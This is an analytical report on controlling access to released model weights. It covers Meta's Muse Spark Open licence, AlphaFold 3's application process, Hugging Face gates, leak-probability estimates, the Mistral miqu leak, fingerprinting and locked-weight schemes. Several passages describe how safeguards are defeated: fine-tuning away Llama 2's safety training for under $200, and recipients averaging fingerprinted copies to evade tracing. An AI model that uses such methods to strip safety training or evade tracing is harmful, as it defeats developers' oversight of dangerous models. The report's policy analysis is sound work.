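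Even more surprisingly, Meta chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that lets people use, change, sell and share the model, with no limit on the number of users and no list of forbidden purposes. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry group OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Brock added that the release was not fully open source, because Meta had published the weights without the training data and other components. By that measure, OPT-175B was more open in 2022, at least in its documentation, because Meta published the training code and the engineers' logbook.

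Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day arguing for American open models, Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described it as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jack Clark had suspected the same motive in 2023. Competition from Chinese developers gave Meta a second reason. Glimmer scored slightly below two Chinese models of similar size or smaller reach on the Artificial Analysis index, and developers had been turning to such models while Meta had nothing new to offer.

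Meta also promised in August to publish the weights of the much more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it planned to publish its weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the promised model as Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, a little over nine weeks after the announcement. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only 42 billion of them to produce each token.

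Meta advertised in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have 1,024 GB of memory between them. The weights would take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits each, so they have to be quantized to fit. At 8 bits they need 816 GB, or about 979 GB with a fifth added for working memory, which just fits. Each machine can read 1,200 GB from memory per second, and the model uses 42 billion parameters per token, or 42 GB at 8 bits. If the machines take turns, they could produce at most about 29 tokens per second for one user, which is fast enough for a conversation. FlexGen was far too slow for that when it ran OPT-175B in 2023.

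Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it. According to the model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), this was meant to make the model harder to misuse without the guardrails Meta uses on its own service. Meta still recommends that developers add their own guardrails. Lambert, who writes about open models, estimated that the extra training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point, a small loss of ability.

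How much protection it provided is harder to judge. Meta said the model had met the thresholds its safety framework sets for release, which suggests the company now has the kind of rule the senators had asked about in 2023. But it published the weights before its full evaluation report, so outsiders could not check the complete evidence until the release was irreversible. Meta also encouraged people to fine-tune the model and supplied software for doing so. Fine-tuning had removed Llama 2's safety training for under $200. Doing the same to a model 12 times as large would cost more, though probably not enough to stop a determined group.

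The best argument that the release added little danger is that anyone looking to misuse a powerful model could already download comparable ones. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models released that summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that had been better than the best Western one before that week. Meta could not have argued this as strongly in 2023 because, as the senators noted, LLaMA was a significant advance on what the public could download. By October 2026 Meta also had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it had released a few days earlier and kept closed.

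### The terms for Muse Spark Open

Meta wrote a new Muse Model License instead of using Apache 2.0 again. The license has what Meta called "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement if it earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business. Many ordinary companies earn more than that, which is $240 million a year, while very few had 700 million users in 2023. Lambert compared the clause to those of other developers who want a share of what hosting companies earn from their models.

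The license allows research and other internal use. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must follow an acceptable use policy. The terms also cover the model's output and models derived from it, so Lambert thought it was unclear whether people could safely train other models on that output. He expected many companies to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, which is roughly what Presser had predicted about LLaMA.

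It is less clear whether people need permission to download the weights. Meta listed four sites that offer them and did not mention an application. gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that no special agreement was necessary, but Mixpeek, a software company, describes the model as "gated on Hugging Face". Both may be partly right. Hugging Face lets developers require people to accept a license and share their contact details before downloading a model, and developers can approve these requests automatically. Meta had used such gates for Llama. If it used one here with automatic approval, it would have a record of who accepted the terms but would not choose who got access. Meta's announcement does not limit the model to researchers.

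The EU's AI Act gives Meta another reason to care how open its models are, because it exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Kitson linked Muse Spark Open to this exemption, which probably helps Meta less than that suggests. The exemption requires a free and open-source license, and a license with revenue limits may not qualify. It also excludes models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Muse Glimmer, which is small and licensed under Apache 2.0, is a much better candidate.

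Wang told Bloomberg that Chinese developers would probably use Muse Spark Open too. He welcomed this and hoped that the center of open AI development would stay in the United States. Two years earlier, Meta had said that the Chinese military researchers behind ChatBIT had used its model without permission.

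## AlphaFold 3 and other weights released on application since 2023

Meta stopped vetting applicants when it released Llama 2, but some developers still do. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules, and how they fit together. Biologists use such predictions to work out what a protein does or whether a potential drug would attach to it.

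### A paper without code

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 in *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*, and Nature published the paper without the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model only through a free website, which did not let them test how a protein would behave in the presence of a potential drug. DeepMind said the website balanced access for researchers against the company's commercial interests, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a Nature news story reposted by Human Progress. Isomorphic Labs was applying the model to drug discovery.

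More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, complaining mainly that other scientists could not reproduce the results. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, suggested a compromise that DeepMind had already used for AlphaMissense, a model that predicts which genetic mutations are harmful. DeepMind had published that model's code but kept the weights. Anyone who wanted to replicate the model had to train it from scratch, which is possible but slow and expensive, so people with bad intentions could not copy it quickly.

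The ASBMB piece also argued that if DeepMind was worried about biological weapons, it should have said so directly. DeepMind published a separate account of its risk assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), but it gave a commercial reason for offering only a website.

DeepMind soon promised to release the model within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code and began accepting requests for the weights.

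### Who can get the weights

The AlphaFold 3 weights are free for researchers at noncommercial organizations. Google DeepMind's request form lists universities, nonprofits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies. It leaves out industrial laboratories, which Meta included in its list for OPT-175B. Applicants must name an organization, so independent researchers are no better off than they were with Meta.

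The form starts by asking for a work email address, a Google account and a web page confirming that the organization exists, or a LinkedIn page if it has no website. These requirements verify where applicants work, and someone with no research record could meet them. In 2022, by contrast, Meta gave priority to applicants with publications and a detailed plan.

Google decides on requests at its "sole discretion" and aims to reply within two to three business days. That would be far quicker than Meta was with OPT-175B. Boston University warns its researchers that university staff cannot intervene in the decision.

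Approved researchers may not:

- use the weights or the predictions for anything commercial, including research on a company's behalf;
- train a similar structure-prediction model on AlphaFold 3's predictions;
- publish the weights or share them outside their own organization.

Approved researchers may publish AlphaFold 3's predictions if they note any changes and pass on Google's terms for using the predictions. They may use only copies of the weights received directly from Google, so a biologist who uses a copy from a friend at another university breaks the terms, even if Google would have approved the biologist's own application.

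Some universities are stricter than Google, whose terms let colleagues share a copy of the weights. In *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, Monash University tells each person to request their own. Monash supplies everything else, and says it leaves the request to users so that they understand the legal limits.

DeepMind has since loosened the terms for the code. The request form still describes a noncommercial Creative Commons license, but the project's GitHub page, *AlphaFold 3*, now lists Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. A drug company can therefore run the code as long as it uses weights other than DeepMind's.

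### The open imitations

A group with enough computing power could train its own version of AlphaFold 3. DeepMind's paper described how the model worked, and the model had learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of experimentally measured structures that places no copyright restrictions on them. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* puts the training set at more than 170,000 protein structures.

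Several groups built models similar to AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, an American startup, released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before DeepMind first shared AlphaFold 3's weights. It initially limited Chai-1's weights to noncommercial use but has since released them under the Apache 2.0 license. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November 2024, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Protenix.

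By 2026 there were at least seven such models, all licensed for commercial use. The Hugging Face page *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers them in a common format and compares their predictions for one protein with its measured structure. The table gives the typical distance, in ångströms, between the predicted and measured positions of the protein's atoms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.

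| Model | Developer | License for the weights | Error in ångströms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | MIT | 0.52 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Noncommercial, on request | 0.61 |
| Protenix-v2 | ByteDance | Apache 2.0 | 0.67 |
| RoseTTAFold3 | University of Washington | BSD | 0.99 |
| OpenDDE | Aureka Research | Apache 2.0 | 1.59 |
| IntelliFold-v2 | IntelligenAI | Apache 2.0 | 1.63 |
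| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | Apache 2.0 | 1.74 |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | Apache 2.0 | 1.75 |

This test only checked that the conversions worked. Each model made a single prediction for a small artificial protein of 68 amino acids, so the ranking in the table could easily change with another protein. Still, every model got the overall shape about right.

The imitations are also easy to run. OpenFold3's weights take up 2 GB, and since February 2026 biologists have been able to run a preview version on a laptop or desktop from a menu in ChimeraX, a popular molecule viewer, according to UCSF ChimeraX's *Making OpenFold Structure Predictions in ChimeraX*.

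Drug companies have backed some of this work, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes. They had an obvious reason, because Google's terms denied them access to the AlphaFold 3 weights. DeepMind had wanted to protect its commercial interests, but excluding companies with money to spend probably strengthened its competitors.

### A copy outside DeepMind's control

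Anyone can download a compressed copy of AlphaFold 3's weights from Hugging Face. LocalFold, a project that runs structure prediction in a web browser, stores them there at 5 bits per weight, in files totaling 265 MB. No leak has been widely reported since the release, perhaps because people who can't get the weights by applying have so many alternatives.

According to LocalFold, the weights belong to DeepMind and downloading them means accepting DeepMind's terms. This is hard to reconcile with the terms, which forbid people to publish the weights or use a copy that did not come from Google. LocalFold does not mention permission from Google, though the company may have given it privately. The GitHub account behind LocalFold also hosts the code for running the seven imitations, but the page with their weights states that AlphaFold 3's weights are "not here and will not be", because DeepMind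 requires people to request them directly.

DeepMind has prepared for leaks better than Meta had. Each weights file contains a unique identifier for the request that produced it, and Google records who downloaded what and when to investigate violations. Meta had a chance to trace the LLaMA leak only because the leaker forgot to remove a download link from the torrent, whereas anyone who reposts an AlphaFold 3 file unchanged also reposts its identifier. However, DeepMind does not explain how it stores the identifier, and if it is only a label in the file, a conversion like LocalFold's might remove it.

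### Access in 2026

Companies can now use AlphaFold 3 too, but they don't get the weights. They request access through Google's cloud service and run the model there on a rented 80 GB GPU. Google Cloud's *AlphaFold 3* advertises the service for commercial drug discovery. The service lets users test molecules of their own design, which the free website restricts. Google thus gives the weights to academics, who would pay little anyway, and withholds them from companies it can charge.

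In October 2026 Google said it would give up to 200 European scientists direct access to its scientific tools, including AlphaFold 3, with $3 million in computing credits (Reuters, *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models*, 2026). That averages $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled.

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a drug design system that it said predicts structures more accurately than AlphaFold 3. The company is keeping the system proprietary, and scientists who build open tools can only guess how it works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. AlphaFold 3 remains restricted, although its developers say they have surpassed it and others have imitated it seven times.

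DeepMind has become less willing to share weights in genetics too. AlphaGenome predicts how stretches of DNA affect the workings of a cell. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, Google has sole discretion over which organizations get its weights, as with AlphaFold 3. AlphaGenome's successor, AlphaGenome 2, came out on 11 November 2026 without downloadable weights. The entry *AlphaGenome 2* in Toolome's directory of biology software lists an API that is free for noncommercial use and, for companies, a private preview or Google's cloud service.

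### The gate built into Hugging Face

DeepMind built its own application process, but a small laboratory doesn't have to. Anyone who publishes a model on Hugging Face can switch on a gate for its page, which works like this:

1. A visitor logs in, reads the owner's terms and agrees to share their username and email address with the owner.
2. The visitor answers any extra questions the owner has added, such as where they work or what they want the model for.
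3. If the owner has chosen automatic approval, the visitor can download the files immediately. If the owner has chosen manual approval, the visitor waits until the owner accepts or rejects the request.
4. The owner can withdraw access later, which stops new downloads.

The third step, approval, determines whether anyone checks a visitor's answers before they get the weights. Suppose a visitor names a university that doesn't exist as their employer. An owner who reviews requests manually would presumably reject this one. With automatic approval, the visitor gets the weights within seconds, and the owner has only a record of their username, email address and false answer.

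Such a list is still useful because the owner can warn users about a fault, show that a particular account accepted the license, or tell a funder how many people use the model. Pyannote, a set of tools for working out who is speaking in a recording, has used a gate in this way. Its developers published one version under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with it, so they had no reason to turn anyone away. They still asked for each user's company or university to learn who their users were.

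Manual approval is closer to what Meta did in 2022. The Mahmood Lab at Harvard Medical School used it for UNI, a model that analyses images of tissue samples, and limited the weights to noncommercial academic research. Applicants had to register on Hugging Face with an institutional email address, and colleagues of an approved researcher had to apply separately. Manual approval is more work for the owner, but a specialized medical model attracts far fewer requests than a chatbot.

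Visitors often can't tell which setting an owner has chosen until they apply, so they can learn little from the label "gated" about how hard a model is to get. Either kind of gate also controls access through only one page, so it doesn't restrict copies that people post elsewhere, as Llama 2's license allowed.

### Proposals for models too risky to release openly

None of these developers set up a gate mainly because it thought the model was dangerous. Several researchers, however, have proposed gates to let scientists study models too dangerous to release to the public. Toh and Jain trace the idea to work by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who recommended staged release and gated access instead of unrestricted release for the most capable models.

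The most direct proposal is in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Developers could keep releasing most models openly. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could offer downloads only to credentialed researchers, through what the paper calls a verified-access program. AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds, so that one company no longer publishes what another has judged too dangerous.

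For vetting, they point to two collections of medical data, dbGaP in the United States and UK Biobank, which admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards. Such vetting would improve on Meta's process. An official at the researcher's institution must also sign any request for restricted dbGaP data, so the institution has something to lose if the data leak. Meta dealt with applicants individually, and its licenses did not require them to store the files securely.

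UK Biobank is a more awkward example because it has long experience of vetting scientists and still decided that vetting was not enough. It used to let researchers download its data, but in 2024 it began moving them to an online platform where they analyse the data without taking a copy. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for wider use, a sandbox where people can experiment with a model without handling the weights. But if the sandbox is good enough, it is hard to see why the riskiest models should be the ones that researchers download.

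Özcan and colleagues argue that a license offers little security once weights are public, citing the reported Chinese military use of Meta's models. They rely instead on choosing the right people in advance. Their advice to developers does not specify who would check credentials or what would happen to a researcher who leaked a model. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

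Toh and Jain would stop downloads sooner. In their scheme, small models for teaching have open weights, while more capable models for research and business may require identity checks, monitoring and gated downloads. The most capable systems have no public download, and vetted organizations use them through hosted services or special agreements. A credentialed researcher could therefore get the weights of a fairly powerful model but probably not those of the most powerful.

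An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to one of the three tiers based on its abilities, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these would apply. A protein design model might therefore be placed in the top tier because of its subject, even if it could do nothing else.

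This gives a better answer than Özcan and colleagues do to the question of who decides, but the enforcement is weaker than it looks. Toh and Jain list monitoring and revocation among the controls that remain for gated systems in the middle tier, but those controls work for a hosted model and not for a downloaded copy.

Such a program seems most likely to be needed in biology, though experts disagree about which models to worry about. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from 2025. The US National Academies found that specialized biological design tools could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level in biology. Both concluded that making a biological weapon with the AI of the time still took considerable expertise. A developer who accepted the National Academies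 report might see no need to restrict a model like AlphaFold 3, while one who accepted the RAND report might restrict access to a chatbot first.

The ASBMB proposal to publish the code but withhold the weights would remove the need to vet scientists. It would stop a person working alone, who could not afford to train the model, but would not hold back a well-funded group for long. Chai Discovery released its imitation of AlphaFold 3 four months after the paper appeared, before DeepMind had published even the code.

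## Why a gate on downloads is hard to enforce

On 5 February 2023, less than three weeks before Meta announced LLaMA, Solaiman warned that gating downloadable systems is "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things within their own circles, and a developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved person shares a screen, lends someone a login or sends the weights on. Solaiman still thought a gate worth having because it makes sharing harder, but LLaMA's weights were on 4chan within a month.

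### The chance of at least one leak

A gate on downloads fails as soon as one recipient publishes the file, however careful the others are. Suppose a developer gives the weights to N recipients, and each of them independently leaks the file with probability p. Then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table's recipient counts are 668, the number of entities Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022, and 4,000, the reported number of researchers who received LLaMA.

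| Chance that each recipient leaks (p) | 668 recipients | 4,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

These values of p are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the real one. To keep the chance of a leak below 5%, p could be at most about one in 13,000 with 668 recipients, or one in 78,000 with 4,000.

The formula probably understates the risk for OPT-175B, because Meta counted entities rather than people. If five people at each entity could copy the file, 3,340 people could leak it, and with p at 0.1% the chance of a leak rises from 49% to 96%. The 4,000 figure for LLaMA doesn't explain much, because the leak came about a week after the announcement, when far fewer people may have had the weights. Either Meta was unlucky or p was well above 0.1% for a model that so many people wanted.

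Leaks by different recipients aren't independent either. Excitement about a model tempts all of them at once, and a security flaw in a shared computing cluster could expose several groups' copies together. For the same average p, this correlation makes a leak somewhat less likely. If p were equally likely to be zero or 0.2% for everyone, the chance of a leak among 668 recipients would be 37% instead of 49%. Differences between recipients have the opposite effect. One applicant who intends to publish the weights makes a leak almost certain, even if the other 667 are trustworthy.

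### Vetting and contracts

Vetting can keep out some of the people most likely to leak. When p is small, the risk of a leak depends mostly on N multiplied by p, so halving either has about the same effect. If p is 0.1%, halving it would cut the risk for OPT-175B from 49% to 28%.

Meta AI gave priority to OPT-175B applicants with a reputation to lose, but it could not tell from the application form how well a group protected its files, or who would join the group the next year and find the weights on a shared disk. Meta AI also planned to keep expanding access. If a developer admits six times as many people, each person must be, on average, about one-sixth as likely to leak the weights for the overall risk to stay the same.

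A contract still applies after the download, which is its main advantage over vetting. Meta AI relied on one when it limited OPT-175B to noncommercial research. But a contract binds only the people who accepted it, and the developer has to find out who broke it. Even then, the developer may not recover much. Shawn Presser estimated that running one A100 processor costs around $2 an hour. At that price, the 1.77 million GPU hours Meta used to train LLaMA would have cost about $3.5 million, far more than most graduate students could pay in damages.

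### Links, takedowns and copies that stay

An expiring link stops people from using an old email to download the weights from the developer's servers. The link has to work long enough for an honest researcher to finish downloading, though, and a leaker needs only one finished download. Meta switched off the signed link in the LLaMA torrent within two hours, but people could still share the files they already had.

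That link also gave Meta a way to trace the leak, but only because the leaker had accidentally left it in. The weights themselves probably would not have helped. A researcher told The Verge that the leaked files matched Meta's official ones, which suggests that Meta sent everyone the same files.

Takedown notices work only on websites that respond to them, and Meta's right to send them was uncertain because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. Even a developer with full control of the original page cannot get a model back after publishing it. Microsoft had this problem in April 2024, when its researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologized on 16 April for missing a required step, "toxicity testing".

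By the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet. One of the new copies, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* on Hugging Face, came with instructions for running it. Although WizardLM 2 had no gate, and so no vetting that could fail, the case is good evidence that leaked weights are hard to withdraw, because few developers could respond to a leak any faster than Microsoft responded to its own mistake.

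A computer can run a downloaded model without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Özcan and colleagues describe open-weight models as having "no undo button". The same is true of a gated model once one person has a copy, although the developer knows whom it approved and can contact them.

### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer can make tracing more reliable by giving each recipient a slightly different model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, did this by fine-tuning each copy to give unusual answers to certain secret prompts. For example, a marked copy would complete "The best thing to bring to a picnic is" with "olives" instead of a more common answer such as "sandwiches". If a leaked model turns up, the developer can try the secret prompts and match the answers to a recipient.

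The answers have to be unusual enough to identify the copy, but forcing a model to give absurd ones damages it. Nasery and colleagues therefore set aside the original model's most likely next tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the next three. This let them put 24,576 marks into an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without a significant drop in its performance. Earlier methods had added a few hundred at most or used gibberish prompts that a thief could easily filter out.

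Many marks survived further training. After Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a copy with 1,024 marks on Stanford's Alpaca examples, 77% of the marks still worked. The developer doesn't need all of them. If it tries M prompts and gets m of the secret answers, the chance that an unmarked model would do as well is at most:

exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ 3)²)

The 3 is the number of tokens they picked each answer from. With 15 secret answers from 20 prompts, the formula gives a probability of less than one in 1,000.

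Recipients can try to avoid identification by pooling their copies. If each mark belongs to a single copy, two recipients can run both models and refuse to answer whenever the outputs differ. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues gave each mark to a random selection of copies. One of their simulations had 2,048 copies and 2,048 marks, with each mark in about 24% of the copies. Any three recipients would share about 29 marks, which they could not detect by comparing their models. A copy from outside the group would carry only about seven of those 29. This difference let the developer identify at least one of the three recipients almost every time in the simulation.

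The number of marks needed to guarantee this rises steeply with the number of people who cooperate. Nasery and colleagues thought large groups were unlikely because running five models for every question costs five times as much as running one. That argument doesn't apply to people who average their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than the original.

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found that averaging copies of a model defeats earlier ways of marking image generators. Their remedy makes the averaged model useless. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 0.5 and then by 2, which leaves the input unchanged. A second copy could use −0.5 and −2 and give the same result. But the average of the two copies is zero in both places, so the averaged model always outputs zero. Fei and colleagues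 changed signs in this way, and also rescaled and rearranged some of the weights. When they averaged two copies of Stable Diffusion 2, a standard measure of image error rose from 23 to 79.

Researchers are still working on the problem for language models, most recently in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), published in November.

Even a perfect mark can only identify the recipient whose copy leaked, and that recipient may have been hacked. It does not help with a copy that somebody runs privately, because the developer cannot prompt that copy. Marking also has a small drawback for research, since no two groups would be studying exactly the same model. It is most useful as a deterrent, provided the developer tells recipients about it in advance.

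### The Mistral leak

The French AI company Mistral gave far fewer people access to a model than Meta did, and it watermarked the model, but the model still leaked in January 2024. VentureBeat reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on or about 28 January. Someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was the company's.

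Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2. The copy was quantized and watermarked.

Each customer is a company, so the formula should count every employee who can reach the file. With p at 0.1%, counting only the ten customers gives a 1% chance of a leak. If 50 employees at each customer could reach the file, there would be 500 possible leakers and the chance would be 39%. Vetting a company doesn't vet everyone who works there, and this employee seems to have acted out of enthusiasm rather than malice, which is hard to screen for.

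Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral find the source, and he did not name the employee or the customer in his statement. If the watermark did help, it was only after the model had become public.

Giving customers a quantized copy also offered little protection. Another user soon posted an unquantized version, which put the weights back in a more convenient format but could not restore the precision lost in rounding. People who tested the model found it very capable. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

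Mistral apparently had no plans to have the model removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old and the company had already made better ones. A leak of a company's newest model, or of one it considered dangerous, would have left the company in a much worse position, with the same few ways to respond.

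### Altered weights and secret keys

Some researchers have tried to build the restriction into the weights themselves. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to publish a model that gives the right answers but runs slowly. Part of each layer in a language model multiplies its input by weights, applies a curved function and multiplies by weights again. The paper's method, TaylorMLP, replaces some of this with a Taylor series, a long sum that gets closer to the curve with every added term. The developer publishes the numbers in the sum, each of which combines several original weights, and withholds the originals.

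The method is meant to let anyone try the model on private data, while people who want full speed must apply for the real weights. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using four added terms matched the original's average accuracy but took 4.3 times as long per token. Using eight terms took about ten times as long, or a third of a second per token.

Taking about half a minute to write a 100-token message is a nuisance for a company with many customers but hardly one for a scammer. Approved applicants would also receive the original weights, which any of them could leak.

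In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead publish a single set of weights with some abilities locked. In their published order, the weights work as an ordinary model. A secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights, and an approved user who applies it gets a second model with extra abilities. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, because rearranging the weights of a finished model would break it. This adds about 5% to the computation required.

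Researchers taught a 180-million-parameter model 400 made-up facts in this way. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Attackers who fine-tuned the public version on half the facts learned nothing about the other half. Someone who knew 85% of the key did almost as badly as someone who knew 5%. Earlier locks, which used a password in the prompt, were much weaker because a little fine-tuning could bypass them.

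These results are promising, but the largest model El Feghali and colleagues tested had 650 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of LLaMA-7B. They offer no proof of security, and they found that fine-tuning leaves traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from teaching the public model the same ability with their own data.

Leaks also remain a problem when the weights are public but need a key to unlock them. By one estimate, the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up only about 266 kilobytes, while the weights would take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A key that small is easy to send to approved users, but also easy for any of them to post. Since everybody would already have the weights, a leaked key would unlock every copy at once. The formula for leaks applies to people with the key just as it does to people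 with the weights.

In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for formal definitions of security in this field, where some proposed protections have already failed security analysis. Cryptography can let people run a model without seeing its weights, with much stronger guarantees, but they describe it as orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally. For now, developers should not rely on altered weights or a key to keep a released model safe.

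### Hosted research environments

The alternative is a hosted research environment, where researchers run their own code on computers that the developer or a trusted third party controls, and the weights stay on those computers. Casper and colleagues described this kind of access for auditors and called it "de facto white-box."

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Whether the developer can end access later | What one dishonest user could leak |
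|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | The researcher's computer | No | The whole model |
| Altered weights | Anyone's computer, slowly | No | The original weights, if approved to receive them |
| Secret key | Anyone's computer | No | A key that unlocks every copy |
| Hosted environment | The host's computers | Yes | Results, and anything that gets past the export limits |

Export limits work best for large models. If a hosted environment let each user export 100 MB a day, copying the 130 GB of LLaMA-65B would take about three and a half years. A 4-bit copy of LLaMA-7B would take only 35 days, so the host would also have to inspect what people export.

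The same limit would also hinder legitimate research. LLaMA-65B produces about 1.3 MB of activations for each token it processes, counting only the output of each layer, so 100 MB would cover fewer than 80 tokens. Researchers would have to do nearly all their analysis inside the environment, with whatever software and computing time the host allowed, and could not easily keep their plans or data private from the host. A developer that ran the environment itself might also be slow to approve a study likely to embarrass it, which is a good reason to have a third party run it.

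A hosted service would have been enough for Stanford's evaluation of OPT-175B. The compression method GPTQ could also have run in a hosted environment, but its value came from people using it on their own hardware. The choice between downloads and a hosted environment should depend on how bad a leak would be. Downloads are probably worth the risk if a leak would only be embarrassing. If it would be dangerous, a hosted environment is the only one of the four arrangements that lets the developer end access afterwards.

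### What an imperfect gate can still do

A gate that will eventually fail can still delay a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year. The first leak would come after an average of about 18 months with 668 recipients and three months with 4,000. OPT-175B is the best example of such a delay, since no leak was widely reported for at least ten months, although the difficulty of running the model was probably part of the reason. LLaMA leaked about a week after its announcement, and Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, by Solaiman's count.

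The delay a gate provides is useful only if the developer uses it. Solaiman notes that substantial research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The gates on LLaMA and Stable Diffusion therefore failed too soon for anyone to learn much. OpenAI did better with GPT-2 in 2019, using the nine months of its staged release to study misuse.

Gates also discourage careless sharing. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta, even though LLaMA was already on file-sharing networks. Stanford and the Vicuna group later published only the differences between their models' weights and LLaMA's. Both had their names on the work and presumably wanted to stay on good terms with Meta. A gate can deter people who intend to follow the rules, but it doesn't deter an anonymous 4chan user.

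Keeping a record of who accepted the terms is easier, because even an automatic form creates one. After a leak, the record's value depends on whether the developer can match the leaked copy to a name. DeepMind put an identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file for this purpose, but no public case yet shows that it works. The LLaMA leak is weak evidence that leaks can be traced this way, because Meta probably could have traced the link but never announced that it had.

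The evidence that terms are obeyed is strongest for limits on commercial use. A business has customers, lawyers and money to lose, and it usually has to tell people what its product does. Drug companies helped pay for open imitations of AlphaFold 3, which they would have had less reason to do if they had felt free to ignore DeepMind's terms. Meta could likewise expect its largest rivals to obey the Llama 2 license. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) says the license's fine print was there "to freeze out competitors". By then Meta was no longer choosing who could download its models, but it could restrain competitors with the license alone.
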